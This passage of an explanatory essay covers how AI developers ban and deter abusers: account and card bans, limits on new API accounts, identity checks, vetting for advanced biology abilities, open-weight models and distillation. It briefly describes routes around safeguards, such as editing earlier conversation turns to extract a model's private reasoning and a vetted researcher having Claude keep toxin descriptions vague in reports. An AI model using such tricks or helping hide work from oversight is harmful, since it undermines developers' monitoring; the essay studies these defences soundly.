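Accounts are the easiest for abusers to replace. Banning a payment card works a little better, especially if the developer also refuses the virtual cards that abusers favour. An organisation usually has the most to lose from a ban, because it can't easily change its staff, projects or reputation, but linking it to particular accounts takes a long investigation. Resellers fall in between. Closing a large one can cut off many abusers at once, though the operator behind the chikungunya request was back within days.

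A developer can also make new accounts less useful to abusers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for extracting the model's private reasoning. An abuser can't get round this just by opening another account, because every new account starts with the same restriction. Low spending limits in the first few weeks would work similarly. They would inconvenience new businesses, so a developer would need a quick way to raise them for customers it has checked.

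### Identity checks and vetted access

Asking for a passport or driving licence makes it harder for a banned user to return, but only if the developer can recognise the person next time. If the developer keeps no record of the documents it checks, the user can show the same one again.

The obvious objection to checking everyone is that it would harm innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, each check costs $1, and 1% of users have no suitable document or refuse to show one. The developer would spend $100 million and shut out a million people, nearly all of them harmless. Some might be too poor to have a passport. Others, such as dissidents or people planning to leave a violent partner, might have good reason to fear having their names attached to their questions.

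Identity checks also create a new collection of documents for criminals to steal. Criminals already collect such documents through phishing pages, and could use them to pass a check in a victim's name. A developer could reduce the risk of theft by using a separate company that checks the document and returns only a scrambled identifier. The developer could then recognise a banned person without holding a copy of their passport, but everyone would have to trust the company.

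Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. This seems better than checking everyone. If one account in 200 triggered a check, the developer in the example would check 500,000 people instead of 100 million. The checks would still burden some honest people, particularly travellers and others who use a VPN for privacy.

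Checking users in advance is most justified for dangerous abilities that few people need. Anthropic found two researchers using Claude for toxin research that could lead to medicines or weapons. Its biology classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it is designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably judge a user's intentions from such technical requests, and that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only to users it has vetted.

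A biologist might have to show where they work, what the project is for and who supervises its safety. These checks could take days, but they would affect thousands of people instead of millions. Losing approval would also be a serious penalty, because a laboratory's reputation is harder to replace than an email address.

Vetting hinders some scientific work. A well-known university will get approval more easily than a small company, a student or a laboratory in a poor country, although their work may be just as valuable. Developers could let professional bodies or partner universities vouch for these applicants, and should explain refusals and allow appeals.

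A respectable employer doesn't prove that the work is safe. Both toxin researchers were working on state-supported programmes, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Vetted users therefore still need monitoring, and the developer should approve a particular project for a limited time rather than give a person blanket approval.

### Open-weight models

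Nobody can ban a person from an open-weight model that they have already downloaded, because it runs on their own machine.

Websites that host model files, like Hugging Face, can still delete such a model's listing or close the publisher's account. For a popular model, this achieves little because thousands of people may already have copies. It could work better for a rare one, such as an image model adapted to make fake nude pictures of a particular woman. If only a few people have the file, deleting the listing may stop it from spreading, though they can upload it again elsewhere.

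Many people also use open-weight models through a company that runs the models for them. That company can monitor requests and ban users much as the developer of a hosted model can. A banned user would have to find another such company or run the model themselves, which for a large model takes expensive hardware and some technical skill.

Anthropic says Alibaba used distillation, training its Qwen models partly on Claude's answers, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy. Some Qwen models are open-weight, so an ability that Anthropic offers only through accounts it can close could end up in files it can't withdraw. This makes the largest distillation campaigns worth disrupting even if some of the traffic returns, because each delay limits how much the copier can collect.

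It isn't clear how often bans push abusers to open-weight models. The Chinese user who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi described running such models locally, and OpenAI says China's strategy for these operations emphasises open-weight models. But the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026 used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't tell why. Stop News returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and Zhipu moved to other hosted models.

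These cases show that hosted models still attract people who have other options. They can't show what most banned users do, because developers notice the users who come back and rarely hear about the rest. Influence operations offer a way to find out, because their websites remain visible after a ban. Suppose developers banned 20 operations, 15 kept publishing at the same rate, and developers found only five of those 15 back on any hosted model. The other ten must have escaped detection, hired writers, or switched to open-weight models. When police seize an operation's computers, investigators could narrow this down by looking for model files and checking when someone first used them.
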